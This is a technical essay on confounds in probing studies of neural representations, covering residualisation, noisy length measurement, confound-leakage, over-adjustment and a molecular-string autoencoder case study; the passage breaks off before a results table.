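Ha and colleagues also tested where the original overlap came from. Replies that contain one component may tend to lack another, so a direction computed as a difference of averages would pick up both. The researchers rebuilt the directions for Llama from sets of replies matched on the other two components. The cosine between reactions and interpretations went from −0.395 to −0.124, and between explorations and interpretations from −0.406 to −0.137. All three directions could still steer the model. About two-thirds of the overlap came from the choice of examples, though this was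 a single run with one model and no error bars on the cosines.

### Interpreting high and low alignment

Overlap in the examples matters just as much for surface confounds. Let r be the correlation between the target and the confound, and suppose a linear probe can read the confound perfectly. The errors of a least-squares probe are uncorrelated with every coordinate of z, so they are also uncorrelated with the confound. The probe's predictions therefore have the same covariance with the confound as the target does, but only a share R² of the target's variance. This gives

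correlation of predictions = r / √(raw R²)

Complexity and length correlate at r = 0.8. If the representation holds only length, the raw R² is 0.64 and the probe's predictions of complexity correlate perfectly with length. If it also holds half of the variance in complexity that length doesn't explain, the predictions correlate with length at 0.88. If it holds everything, the correlation is still 0.8, because complex sentences tend to be longer. A high correlation with length therefore doesn't by itself count against a probe. Researchers should compare it with r, since the excess shows how much more closely the predictions follow length than complexity itself does.

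A high cosine is harder to interpret because the probe may be using the confound, cancelling it, or reflecting a real correlation between the concept and the confound. If the probe successfully cancels the confound, the correlation of predictions will be near zero, which distinguishes this case from the other two. Telling those two apart requires residualisation or examples in which the concept and the confound are uncorrelated.

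If the correlation of predictions is near zero, the concept probe's output has almost no linear relationship with the confound probe's output on the texts tested. This is useful evidence that the concept probe is not relying on the confounds in the panel, provided the confound probes are accurate. The result may not hold for other texts, where the coordinates can covary differently. A low cosine alone is much weaker evidence, as the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) showed.

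The cosine is still the right measure for predicting how steering affects the confound probe. Moving a representation one unit along the concept direction changes the confound probe's output by ‖u‖ times the cosine, where u is the confound probe's weight vector, regardless of correlations in the data. With directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), steering along one leaves the other probe's output unchanged, even if the two outputs correlate at 0.8 across texts.

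## Confounds that residualisation misses

Residualisation subtracts only what the regression g predicts from the confound panel. Information about a confound such as length remains if g has the wrong functional form or the panel measures length badly, and a confound missing from the panel remains entirely. When researchers subtract from the representation instead of the target, they can add information about the confound.

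### Regressions with the wrong shape

Suppose a target depends on nothing but length and equals log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. A researcher residualises it with a linear regression on T. For five texts of 4 to 64 tokens, the best straight line is g = 2.5 + 0.0605T:

| Tokens | Target | Prediction from length | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.74 | −0.74 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.98 | 0.02 |
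| 16 | 4 | 3.47 | 0.53 |
| 32 | 5 | 4.44 | 0.56 |
| 64 | 6 | 6.37 | −0.37 |

The line accounts for 87% of the target's variance, but the residuals are low for the shortest and longest texts and high in between. They are still a function of length alone. Whether a probe can predict them depends on the form in which the representation z holds length. These are the highest residual R² values possible:

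| What z holds | Linear probe | Flexible nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 1.00 |
| log T | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| T and log T | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Real representations are probably closer to the last row than to the first. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a limited range of character counts, such as 35 to 55. A linear probe can give each range its own weight and so approximate almost any smooth function of the count. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* describes a curved representation of character count in Llama-3.1-8B as well.

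A linear g also misses interactions between confounds. If the target depends on the share of brackets in a text, c_v/T, no weighted sum of the bracket count c_v and the length T will match it.

A researcher can check the shape of g by using a flexible model to predict the residualised target from the confounds on held-out texts. With enough texts, even the average residual within each range of lengths would reveal the pattern in the table. If the model succeeds, g needs more terms or a different form. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, suggest polynomials or random forests, which average many decision trees. They warn that an overly powerful model also explains some variance by chance, and so removes signal unrelated to the confound.

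Cross-fitting reduces that risk. *Glyph* (2026), which tests associations between concepts and outcomes in medical scans, divides its data into five parts and computes the residuals for each scan with models that did not train on that scan. A flexible g then cannot memorise the values it is supposed to predict.

### Adjusting the predictions

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2020) showed that linear adjustment of each feature can be insufficient, and proposed adjusting at the level of the model's predictions. Non-normal features are one reason for incomplete removal, according to the account of their work by Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*. Applied to a probe, the idea works like this:

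1. Train the probe on the raw target and the unedited representation.
2. On held-out texts, regress the target on the confounds alone.
3. Regress it again on the confounds and the probe's prediction together.

The gain in R² is the incremental R² of the probe's prediction, which is 0.18 in the worked example with z = (c, a). The researcher adjusts only one variable instead of hundreds of coordinates, and the method works for any kind of probe.

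The method does not correct a regression that has the wrong shape, however. If the target is log₂ T, a perfect probe still adds 0.13 when the regression includes only T, and adds nothing once the regression includes log T. The method can also understate what the representation holds, because a probe trained with a penalty on large weights may rely on length and neglect a weaker signal.

### Noisy measurements

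Even a regression with the correct functional form fails if the panel contains an inaccurate measure of the confound. Let c be the true confound, y the target and x the probe's output, all scaled to variance 1. Suppose c has correlation a with y and b with x, and x and y are otherwise unrelated. The correlation between x and y is then ab, and controlling for c would reduce it to zero.

The researcher has only a noisy measurement m. Its reliability λ is the share of its variance that comes from c. If the noise is random, m correlates with c at √λ, with y at a√λ and with x at b√λ. The partial correlation between x and y given m is

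(r_xy − r_xm r_ym) / √((1 − r_xm²)(1 − r_ym²))

and substituting the three correlations gives

partial correlation = ab(1 − λ) / √((1 − a²λ)(1 − b²λ))

For a = b = 0.9:

| Reliability λ | Partial correlation that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.81 |

Psychologists conventionally accept a reliability of about 0.8. At that level, two variables that share nothing except the confound still have a partial correlation of 0.46 here. Stronger correlations with the confound make the problem worse. If a and b are both 1, the formula gives a partial correlation of 1 for any λ below 1. *A single determinant for the rate of yeast protein evolution* also derives this limit. Networks often encode length very accurately, so b can be close to 1.

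The residual R² is distorted less than the partial correlation. If z holds only the exact length, with a = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, a linear probe reaches a residual R² of 0.09 when it should score 0. Adding the measured length to the probe's inputs raises this to 0.46, because the probe can now use the difference between the true and measured lengths. This addition helps when the measurement is exact but is risky otherwise.

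A larger dataset does not remove the leftover correlation, because it is not a sampling error. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulate ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise with temperature. In a sample of 120 days, the two correlate at 0.49. Controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which have a reliability of 0.40, leaves a partial correlation of 0.33, while controlling for the recorded temperature leaves −0.02. Over 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, controlling for the ratings leaves a significant correlation 92% of the time. Larger samples make such false positives more likely, which is a concern for probing studies that use thousands of texts.

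Length is measured noisily when researchers count words or characters but the model works in tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compares ten tokenisers on eight kinds of text. For most kinds, the number of characters per token differed between tokenisers by roughly 20% to 50%. The number of words per token also varies with how common the words are. Some tokenisers average well above 0.75 words per token for the most common English words, but the average is only 0.35 to 0.45 for words drawn at random from a dictionary.

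The logarithm of a text's character count is the logarithm of its token count plus the logarithm of its characters per token. If these two parts vary independently in a hypothetical set of texts, with standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.15, the reliability λ is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.0225) = 0.8. Choosing texts of similar length lowers the reliability, because the variation in token count shrinks and the error does not. If the first standard deviation falls to 0.15, λ is only 0.5.

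The error may also depend on the target, which the formula does not allow for. Roberts and colleagues found about 25% more characters per token in essays than in technical papers. If the target is how technical a text is, matching or residualising on character count leaves the technical texts with more tokens, which the probe can use.

The remedy for length, token counts and token entropy is to compute them with the tokeniser of the model under study, which makes λ equal to 1. Character counts may still belong in the panel, since Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up token lengths to track its position in a line. Some confounds, such as question difficulty, cannot be counted exactly. Researchers can measure these twice to estimate their reliability, or follow Westfall and Yarkoni's recommendation to use structural equation models, which represent the true confound and its measurement error separately.

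### Unlisted confounds

A good residual score rules out only the confounds in the panel. Adding one more variable can change the result greatly. Carmichael's partial correlation for Qwen 2.5 7B fell by more than half once next-token entropy was added. Balancing a dataset has the same limit. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) balanced three surface cues in questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and stress that this protects only against the cues they observed.

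Nobody can list every confound, but a sensitivity analysis shows how strong an unmeasured confound would have to be to explain the result. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) develops such an analysis for regression. To apply it to a probe, let R² be the squared partial correlation between the probe's held-out predictions and the target, given the panel, and let f² = R²/(1 − R²).

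Suppose an unmeasured confound explains a share p of the variance in the predictions that the panel leaves unexplained. Suppose it also explains a share q of the variance in the target that the panel and the predictions leave unexplained. It can account for the whole association only if

q × p/(1 − p) ≥ f²

Setting p equal to q gives the robustness value, the strength that a confound would need on both sides:

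RV = (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)/2

A harsher version assumes that the confound explains all the remaining variance in the target, so q = 1. The required share p then equals R².

| Squared partial correlation | Robustness value | Share p needed if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Researchers can judge whether a confound of that strength is plausible by comparing it with the confounds they measured. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) leaves out each measured variable in turn and calculates how much that variable explains beyond the others. For a probe, length is a natural benchmark. If an unmeasured confound would have to be much stronger than length to explain the result, the result is fairly safe.

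But the noisy measurement above shows how this can go wrong. A partial correlation of 0.46 has a robustness value of 0.40, which seems high enough to be reassuring, even though the true length would explain the association completely. A benchmark based on the badly measured length could fail to reveal this.

For effects expressed as ratios of probabilities, the corresponding measure is the E-value, which equals RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) for a risk ratio RR. Lehmann and colleagues found that models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to answer correctly when the larger item was also more popular. The E-values for the two ends of that range are 1.43 and 1.81, so a hidden cue would need risk ratios of at least that size with both popularity and correct answers to explain the effect. A cue that strong seems plausible.

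### Confound-leakage

In the preprint of *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) used the target as its own confound to show that confound regression can add information about the confound. This is the most extreme case, because no confound can share more information with the target than the target itself. If the regression worked as intended, removing the target from every feature should make prediction harder.

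In one study, researchers trained a decision tree, a model that sorts examples by a series of thresholds, to predict whether a bank's customers would sign up for a term deposit. With the original features, the AUROC was 0.75. After the researchers regressed the target out of every feature, it rose to 0.98, although the median correlation between the original and edited features was 0.99.

A rise does not by itself prove leakage. In the worked example, subtracting length from 10c + s reveals a signal that length was hiding. Hamdan and colleagues therefore shuffled each feature across customers before the regression, which destroys any information about the target. The shuffled features scored 0.52 without the regression and 0.98 with it, the same as the real features, so the regression must have supplied the information. (The published version gives 0.48 and 0.99.)

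An invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose a feature records whether a sentence contains a comma, and 52% of complex sentences and 50% of simple ones do. Regressing out complexity subtracts each group's average:

| Sentence | With a comma | Without a comma |
|---|---|---|
| Complex | 1 − 0.52 = 0.48 | 0 − 0.52 = −0.52 |
| Simple | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 0 − 0.50 = −0.50 |

Before residualisation, the feature carried almost no information about complexity, but now each of its four values occurs in only one group. A decision tree can separate the groups perfectly with thresholds at −0.51, 0 and 0.49. A neural network can learn the same pattern because it can also respond differently to different ranges of a value. A linear probe fitted by least squares gives the feature a weight of zero because both groups average zero.

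The effect is also large in real data. Hamdan and colleagues trained a decision tree on two yes-or-no features from a heart disease dataset, and it had 117 nodes and an AUROC of 0.74. After they removed the target from the features, a tree with five nodes reached 0.99. Across ten datasets, removing the target improved the performance of decision trees in eight, and of random forests and neural networks in seven each. They found no leakage with linear models but do not rule it out.

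Continuous features can leak the confound after residualisation if they have a skewed distribution or few decimal places. If a feature has one decimal place and the regression subtracts a small multiple of the confound, the later decimals of the residual encode the confound. In a simulation with a random target, rounding a feature to one decimal place raised the R² after confound removal from −1.03 to 0.70. Leakage from skewed features grew with the number of features.

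Regressing out ordinary confounds can also cause leakage. Hamdan and colleagues used speech recordings from 126 people to distinguish those with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from controls. Regressing out depression scores, which correlated with the diagnosis at 0.61, raised a random forest's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.91. When the features were shuffled before the regression, the AUROC still reached 0.84, so much of the apparent performance could come from leakage. They fitted every regression on the training folds alone, so fold-wise fitting does not prevent leakage.

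The shuffling test can miss leakage that depends on how a feature's distribution differs between confound groups. In one simulation, removing the confound raised the R² from 0.29 to 0.42, even though the feature and target were related only through the confound. The increase did not appear with ordinary shuffling, but it did with shuffling within each confound group.

Many representations have vulnerable features. Some are exactly zero for most texts, such as the sparse features that interpretability researchers extract from language models. Regressing out length turns each zero into a multiple of the text's length, which a nonlinear probe could learn to recognise. EleutherAI saw a similar effect in preliminary experiments, where neural networks often extracted the removed concept better when trained on representations after confound regression than on the originals.

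LEACE avoids leakage but can leave much nonlinear information behind. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) used LEACE to erase gender, safety and sycophancy from the representations of 13 language models. A small neural network trained afterwards still beat the majority-class baseline by about 19 percentage points on average, and fell to chance in only 5 of the 39 combinations of model and concept. Their own nonlinear eraser brought that average margin close to zero, but they tested it with only one type of probe and offer no guarantee against others.

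For a nonlinear probe, it is therefore safer to adjust the target or the predictions than to edit the representation. The regression g must then be at least as flexible as the probe, since a nonlinear probe can compute log T from T even when a linear one cannot.

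## When residualisation removes the concept itself

Residualisation removes everything about the target that the confound panel predicts, which may include part of the concept. Epidemiologists call this over-adjustment. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, define it as adjustment that increases bias instead of reducing it, and note that whether it has happened depends on the research question.

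### Common cause, consequence and constituent

A surface property can correlate with a concept because something else causes both, because the concept produces the surface property, or because the surface property is part of what the concept means. In these diagrams, → means "causes" and ⇒ means "is part of the definition of". The double arrow follows the notation in Berrie, Arnold and colleagues (2022). *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs (DAGs)* uses double lines for variables that are computed from other variables.

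| Relation | Diagram | Is subtracting right? |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | length ← genre → complexity | Yes, if the question is whether the network encodes more than length |
| Consequence | problem difficulty → answer length | Only if the question is about difficulty apart from its effect on length |
| Constituent | token entropy ⇒ richness of vocabulary | No, unless the question is about the rest of the definition |

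Sentences in legal texts tend to be long and complex, but a sentence can be long without being complex, so subtracting length is compatible with what complexity means. The same is true when the researcher's choice of examples creates the correlation, as in the invented collection of short simple sentences and long complex ones.

When the concept is a constituent of the confound, subtraction changes what is being measured. Length is the sum of all the token counts, so a bracket count residualised on length measures how many more brackets a text has than is usual for its length, not how many it has. Berrie and colleagues describe the same change in nutrition research. If a study of carbohydrates and diabetes controls for total energy intake, it estimates the effect of eating carbohydrates in place of fat or protein, and can no longer estimate the effect of eating more carbohydrates overall.

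Snoek and colleagues divide the information about a target into "true signal", which is unrelated to the confound, and "confounded signal", which is related to both the target and the confound. These names fit cases where a common cause produces both the concept and the surface property, but when the surface property is a consequence or a constituent of the concept, part of the "confounded signal" is the concept itself.

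Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested how much it matters whether a feature only correlates with the correct answer or also affects it. The title "Titanic" may predict a positive film review because of how the reviews were collected, but replacing it with another title would not change the sentiment. Joshi and colleagues describe features like the word "not", whose removal can change the correct answer, as necessary but not sufficient.

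Their experiment used a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks added to some of the examples, and the necessary one was the share of words the two sentences have in common. They balanced the training data so that neither feature predicted the label, then used INLP to remove each feature from the representation. Removing the exclamation marks had little effect on accuracy. Removing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the hardest cases, where the sentences share most of their words but one does not follow from the other. The small effect of removing the exclamation marks suggests that this drop was not due only to the damage INLP can do to a representation regardless of what it removes.

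### Subtracting a consequence

Harder problems draw longer answers, so a researcher who probes for difficulty may want to control for answer length. Suppose difficulty d and answer length ℓ both have variance 1, and

ℓ = 0.8d + 0.6e

where e is chance variation in how the model writes its answer. At the end of the prompt, the representation holds d exactly but cannot hold e, because the model has not yet written anything. A probe for difficulty therefore has a raw R² of 1. The residualised target is

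d − 0.8ℓ = 0.36d − 0.48e

The residualised target, d − 0.8ℓ, has variance 0.13 + 0.23 = 0.36. Difficulty, d, accounts for 0.13 of this, so the residual R² is 0.13/0.36 ≈ 0.36. In general, the residual R² is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between difficulty and length. At r = 0.9 it is only 0.19, even though the network represents difficulty perfectly, because most of the residualised target is chance variation in length with its sign reversed. Adding ℓ to the probe's inputs raises the R² to 1 in this example, because the probe can then compute d − 0.8ℓ.

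The loss is probably greater for models that reason at length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that the correlation between output length and human-rated difficulty rises with the depth of reasoning. Prompt length is a safer control because the prompt exists before the model starts to answer, so its length cannot be a consequence of the representation. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a difficulty probe keeps a positive partial correlation with difficulty after controls for prompt length and topic. But even prompt length may partly depend on difficulty, if harder problems take more words to state.

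Answer length may also be a consequence of the representation being probed. Merzouk and colleagues partly predicted it from the prompt's representation. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *LARFT* (2026) interpret such results as planning. If a network uses its estimate of difficulty to set the length, regressing length out of the representation also removes some of that estimate.

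Subtracting a consequence can also strengthen a result. In a simulation by Smit and colleagues, more education reduced smoking, which lowered the risk of breast cancer, but education's other effects raised it. The total effect was an increase of 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking raised the estimate to 13 points because it removed the reduction in risk that came from less smoking.

The same structure appears in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026), which measures how directly models' representations move as the models solve 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic. Directness is the distance between a path's start and end points divided by the distance travelled. Longer paths are less direct for purely mathematical reasons. For example, a random walk of N steps ends about √N steps from its start, so its directness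 is about 1/√N.

Harder problems had less direct paths in the raw data. Gjølbye and colleagues then regressed directness on the logarithm of answer length and correlated the residuals with difficulty. These are the median correlations for six models trained to reason and their ordinary counterparts:

| Type of problem | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
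| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic (Boolean satisfiability) | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Gjølbye and colleagues describe this as a reversal in all three domains. That fits the reasoning models' medians, but the ordinary models' medians for programming and mathematics are still negative. Subtracting length is right for their question of whether difficulty changes the path in ways other than making it longer. It would be wrong for measuring how direct the paths on hard problems are, because the extra length is part of difficulty's effect.

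### Erasing a consequence within each class

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives a medical example and a partial remedy. Doctors insert a chest tube to treat a collapsed lung, so a tube on an X-ray is largely a consequence of the disease. In the dataset, 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. Erasing tube information with LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. The AUROC of a nonlinear probe fell much less, from 0.918 to 0.897.

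The damage grows with the association. Let β be the difference between the two percentages, here 0.77, and let Δ be the distance between the average probe scores for sick and healthy patients with the same tube status, in standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed and Δ is the same with and without a tube, then after erasure the AUROC for comparing sick patients who have a tube with healthy patients who do not is

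AUROC = Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

At β = 1 this is 0.5, no matter how large Δ was. In the X-ray data, the AUROC for these pairs fell from 0.949 to 0.614.

The remedy is to estimate the tube's direction separately in patients with and without the disease, and to erase only those directions. If a representation encodes only the diagnosis, patients with the same diagnosis do not differ by tube status, so this method does not change the representation, whereas LEACE would erase the diagnosis. If the representation encodes only the tube, both methods erase it. On the X-rays, the linear probe still had an AUROC of 0.865 after this erasure, which suggests that most of its success did not come from a separate tube signal.

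The method needs patients who have either a collapsed lung or a tube, but not both. The dataset has 1,943 images of a collapsed lung without a tube but only 170 of a tube without a collapsed lung, so the estimate of the tube's effect is rough for patients without a collapsed lung. If every patient with a collapsed lung had a tube and no other patient did, the method could not separate the effect of the tube from that of the collapsed lung.

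### Three benchmarks for three kinds of reasoning

Sahoo and colleagues worked with labels that overlap completely with a confound. They wanted to know whether a language model, Qwen3-14B, represents deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation) differently. They took 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks:

| Label | Benchmark | Task | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
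| Deduction | LogiQA 2.0 | Logic questions about a passage | 4 |
| Induction | ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 4 |
| Abduction | αNLI | Choosing the hypothesis that best explains two observations | 2 |

They recorded the representation at the last token of the prompt and trained a logistic regression at every layer to predict the label. At layer 32 of 40, the regression was 100% accurate in cross-validation.

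Sahoo and colleagues then fitted a ridge regression that predicted the layer-32 representation from the benchmark a task came from, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. After they subtracted its predictions from the representation, a new probe was about 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

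### Why the drop to chance was certain

The result follows from the design. Let the panel contain one column for each benchmark, equal to 1 for tasks from that benchmark and 0 for the rest. The proof takes two lines:

1. Least-squares residuals are orthogonal to every column of the panel, so the residual representations of each benchmark's tasks add up to zero.
2. Each label applies to exactly one benchmark's tasks, so the average residual representation is zero for every label.

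Adding option count and response length to the panel does not change either line. Once the label averages are equal, logistic regression cannot achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, by a theorem of Belrose and colleagues. With three equally common labels, a constant guess is right a third of the time. The measured score may differ from 33.3% because ridge regression leaves a small part of each average and cross-validation adds sampling error.

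The proof does not mention what the network represents. Consider three imaginary networks:

| What the representation holds | Accuracy before subtraction | Accuracy after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Only the kind of reasoning | 100% | 33.3% |
| Only the format of the benchmark | 100% | 33.3% |
| Both | 100% | 33.3% |

The test gives the same result for all three, so this design cannot distinguish format from reasoning, and the drop to chance cannot show that the separation was due only to format. Including the benchmark in the panel amounts to using the target as its own confound, as Hamdan and colleagues did deliberately.

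The rule for residual R² leads to the same conclusion. When the panel predicts the target perfectly, the confound-only R² is 1 and the residualised target is zero for every task. The residual R² is then undefined because no variance is left to explain.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that a regression that includes the benchmark can explain nearly all the variance and may remove genuine signal along with format. They suggest subtracting only option count and response length, but leave that analysis to future work.

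The milder analysis would be informative about those two variables, but it probably would not settle the question. Sahoo and colleagues found that a probe restricted to LogiQA and ARC was still nearly perfect, although both have four options. Subtracting option count would leave the difference between these benchmarks intact, and subtracting response length would remove it only if length tracked it very closely. Accuracy would therefore probably stay well above chance, but the benchmarks also differ in subject matter, vocabulary and style, any of which could explain the remaining accuracy. Response length is also a problem because the model writes its response after the point where the researchers read the representation. If different kinds of reasoning take different amounts of text, subtracting length removes a consequence of the concept.

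### The other evidence about format

Sahoo and colleagues support their conclusion with several other results. One is that a probe for the benchmark was also 100% accurate before the subtraction and about 33.5% accurate after it. This adds no further evidence, because the benchmark labels and the reasoning labels divide the tasks in the same way.

They also report that a logistic regression given only the number of answer options was 33.3% accurate, which they take as confirmation that option count is an easy cue. The figure looks wrong. Two options always mean abduction, so a classifier should get all 250 of those tasks right. Guessing deduction for all 500 tasks with four options would get another 250 right, for a total of 500 out of 750, or 66.7%. A classifier that gives the same answer to every task would be 33.3% accurate, so one possible explanation is that the feature did not vary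 in the data the classifier received. If the same error affected the main regression, option count was not really in the panel, although the benchmark columns would have removed its effect anyway.

In another test, Sahoo and colleagues assigned each text of the model's written reasoning to the most similar of the short descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning. The assignment matched the label in 42.5% of cases, and they conclude that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks. But if the figure covers all 750 tasks, it is clearly above the 33.3% expected from guessing, which would have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The texts may differ in their reasoning or only in their topics. The test also compares them using the model's own last-layer representations, and it is unclear how well these capture a style of reasoning.

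Sahoo and colleagues used steering to test whether the separation affects the model's behaviour. They took the difference between the average representations of two kinds of task and added it to the model's representation while it retried tasks it had failed. The model then solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the targeted one, so p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

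The test used at most 15 tasks, so 40.0% is at most six successes. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 = 0.048, which requires the targeted direction to outperform all of them. If there were 15 tasks with independent outcomes, and random directions succeeded 31.7% of the time, a targeted direction with a true success rate of 50% would reach p < 0.05 only about 29% of the time. With a true rate of 60%, nearly twice the random rate, it would do so only about 56% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a large effect.

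A larger version would still be hard to interpret. A network could represent deduction and induction differently without solving more logic problems when someone pushes its representation towards that of an average science question. If the push did help, the improvement could come from format, because the direction contains every difference between the benchmarks.

In their strongest argument, which concerns the labels, Sahoo and colleagues note that ARC questions may require a mix of reasoning types. If some of them do not need induction, a probe that detected only induction should misclassify them, yet the probe made no errors. This is good evidence that the probe can identify the benchmark, but it does not show that the representation lacks information about reasoning, because a network that represents both the benchmark and the type of reasoning would produce the same perfect score.

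### Labels that vary within one dataset

To settle this, a researcher needs tasks that share a source and format but require different kinds of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues propose benchmarks that use one format for every kind of reasoning, and probes for subtypes of reasoning within LogiQA.

Each abduction task in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) has a rule, such as "All people that had a fun time are smiling", and an observation, such as "These people are smiling". The hypothesis to infer is that these people had a fun time. Swapping the observation and the hypothesis turns the task into a deduction with the same rule and almost the same words. Source, number of options and length then no longer predict whether a task is abductive or deductive, so subtracting their effects would leave the difference between the two kinds of reasoning intact.

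The one remaining surface difference is which half of the rule the second sentence repeats. In these tasks, that difference is a constituent of the concept because it makes one inference deductive and the other abductive, so subtracting it would remove the concept again. A researcher could instead check whether a probe trained on these tasks also works on arguments that are worded differently.

Another option is to pair every label with every format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* does this for probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In earlier studies, test prompts usually had the structured format of a benchmark and ordinary prompts did not. The paper uses a two-by-two design that partly separates label from format. Linear probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format and did not generalise across free-form prompts.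 This is much better evidence about format than Sahoo and colleagues' residualised score, because the probes in this design could have followed the label instead.

When a dataset already contains several labels per group, a researcher can simply score the probe within groups. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, examined claims that a probe can tell from the first few tokens of an answer whether the answer will be correct. AUROC compares pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, so it splits into two parts:

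pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

where λ is the share of pairs in which both answers are to the same problem. Anything that depends only on the problem, such as its difficulty, has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5. When Bulut reconstructed a published probe that reads the representation after four tokens, its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but within problems it was 0.496. The probe could evidently tell hard problems from easy ones but not a good attempt from a bad one. A probe that Bulut trained specifically for differences within problems found only a small signal, mostly from three problems.

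If a study has only one answer per problem, λ is 0 and the pooled score contains no within-problem comparisons. The same is true of the three reasoning benchmarks, where all tasks in a benchmark have the same label.

Comparing answers to the same problem was right for Bulut's question, which was about the attempt. It would be over-adjustment for a researcher who wants to know whether the network represents difficulty, because every answer to a problem has the same difficulty, so the comparison removes all variation in difficulty.

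## All three tests applied to a model of molecular strings

Researchers who probe for the difficulty of a question or the kind of reasoning it requires depend on dataset labels, because no formula gives these properties. Molecules are easier to study because software can calculate many of their properties from their structure. This also works for molecules that a model generates, so a researcher can steer the model and measure the result exactly. Elabid and colleagues used this advantage in their May 2026 study, which combines residualisation, the alignment test and steering.

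### Molecules written as strings

The model reads molecules in SELFIES, a notation introduced in *Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES)* (2019). SELFIES writes a molecule as a sequence of symbols in square brackets. Each heavy atom (any atom other than hydrogen) has its own symbol, and a sign in front of the element shows a double (=) or triple (#) bond to the previous atom. Software fills in most of the hydrogen.

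Ring and branch symbols describe shapes other than a simple chain. A branch symbol starts a side chain, and a ring symbol bonds the current atom to an earlier one. Both need a number, which gives the length of the side chain or how many atoms to count back. Lo, Pollice and colleagues (2023), in *Recent advances in the Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES) library*, explain that SELFIES reuses its ordinary symbols as digits. After a ring or branch symbol, `[C]` means 0, `[Ring2]` means 2 and `[=Branch1]` means 4, and the software then adds 1. They give these examples:

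| Molecule | String | Symbols | Heavy atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | `[C][=C][C][=C][C][=C][Ring1][=Branch1]` | 8 | 6 |
| Methylcyclobutane | `[C][C][C][C][C][Ring1][Ring2]` | 7 | 5 |
| Acetic acid | `[O][C][=Branch1][C][=O][=C]` | 6 | 4 |

In benzene, `[Ring1]` closes a ring and `[=Branch1]` is read as a number, which makes the last carbon bond to the atom five places back. In acetic acid, the last symbol specifies a double bond, but the carbon it attaches to has only one bond left, so the software makes a single bond instead. Rules like this turn every possible sequence of symbols into a valid molecule. *SELFIES and the future of molecular string representations* (2022) illustrates that with the older notation, SMILES, most of a generative model's representation space can correspond to invalid strings.

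### The model, the descriptors and the panel

The model is a variational autoencoder. An encoder compresses each string into a representation of 256 numbers, from which a decoder rebuilds the string. Training adds random noise to the representation and penalises deviation from a standard normal distribution, which encourages nearby representations to decode to similar molecules.

Alberts, Schilter and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Molecular Structure*, had collected the 794,403 molecules from chemical reactions in US patents, keeping only those with more than 5 and fewer than 35 heavy atoms. Elabid and colleagues used 80% of them for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing. The model saw only the strings. Afterwards, they used the chemistry software RDKit to compute 15 properties of each molecule, which chemists call descriptors. These four matter most here:

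| Descriptor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Heavy-atom count | Number of atoms other than hydrogen |
| cLogP | Estimated preference for octanol, an oily solvent, over water, on a logarithmic scale |
| TPSA | Surface area due to polar atoms, mainly oxygen and nitrogen |
| FractionCSP3 | Share of the carbon atoms that have only single bonds |

RDKit calculates cLogP by summing contributions from individual atoms, as *Differential Subcellular Distribution of Cytokinins* explains when applying it to plant hormones. cLogP can therefore rise simply because a molecule gets larger.

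The confound panel contains the SELFIES string's length, branch token count, ring token count and token entropy. Elabid and colleagues residualised each descriptor on this panel and trained linear probes for both the raw and residualised versions.

### The scores as shares of total variance

These are the results for the network that Elabid and colleagues selected as their main model:

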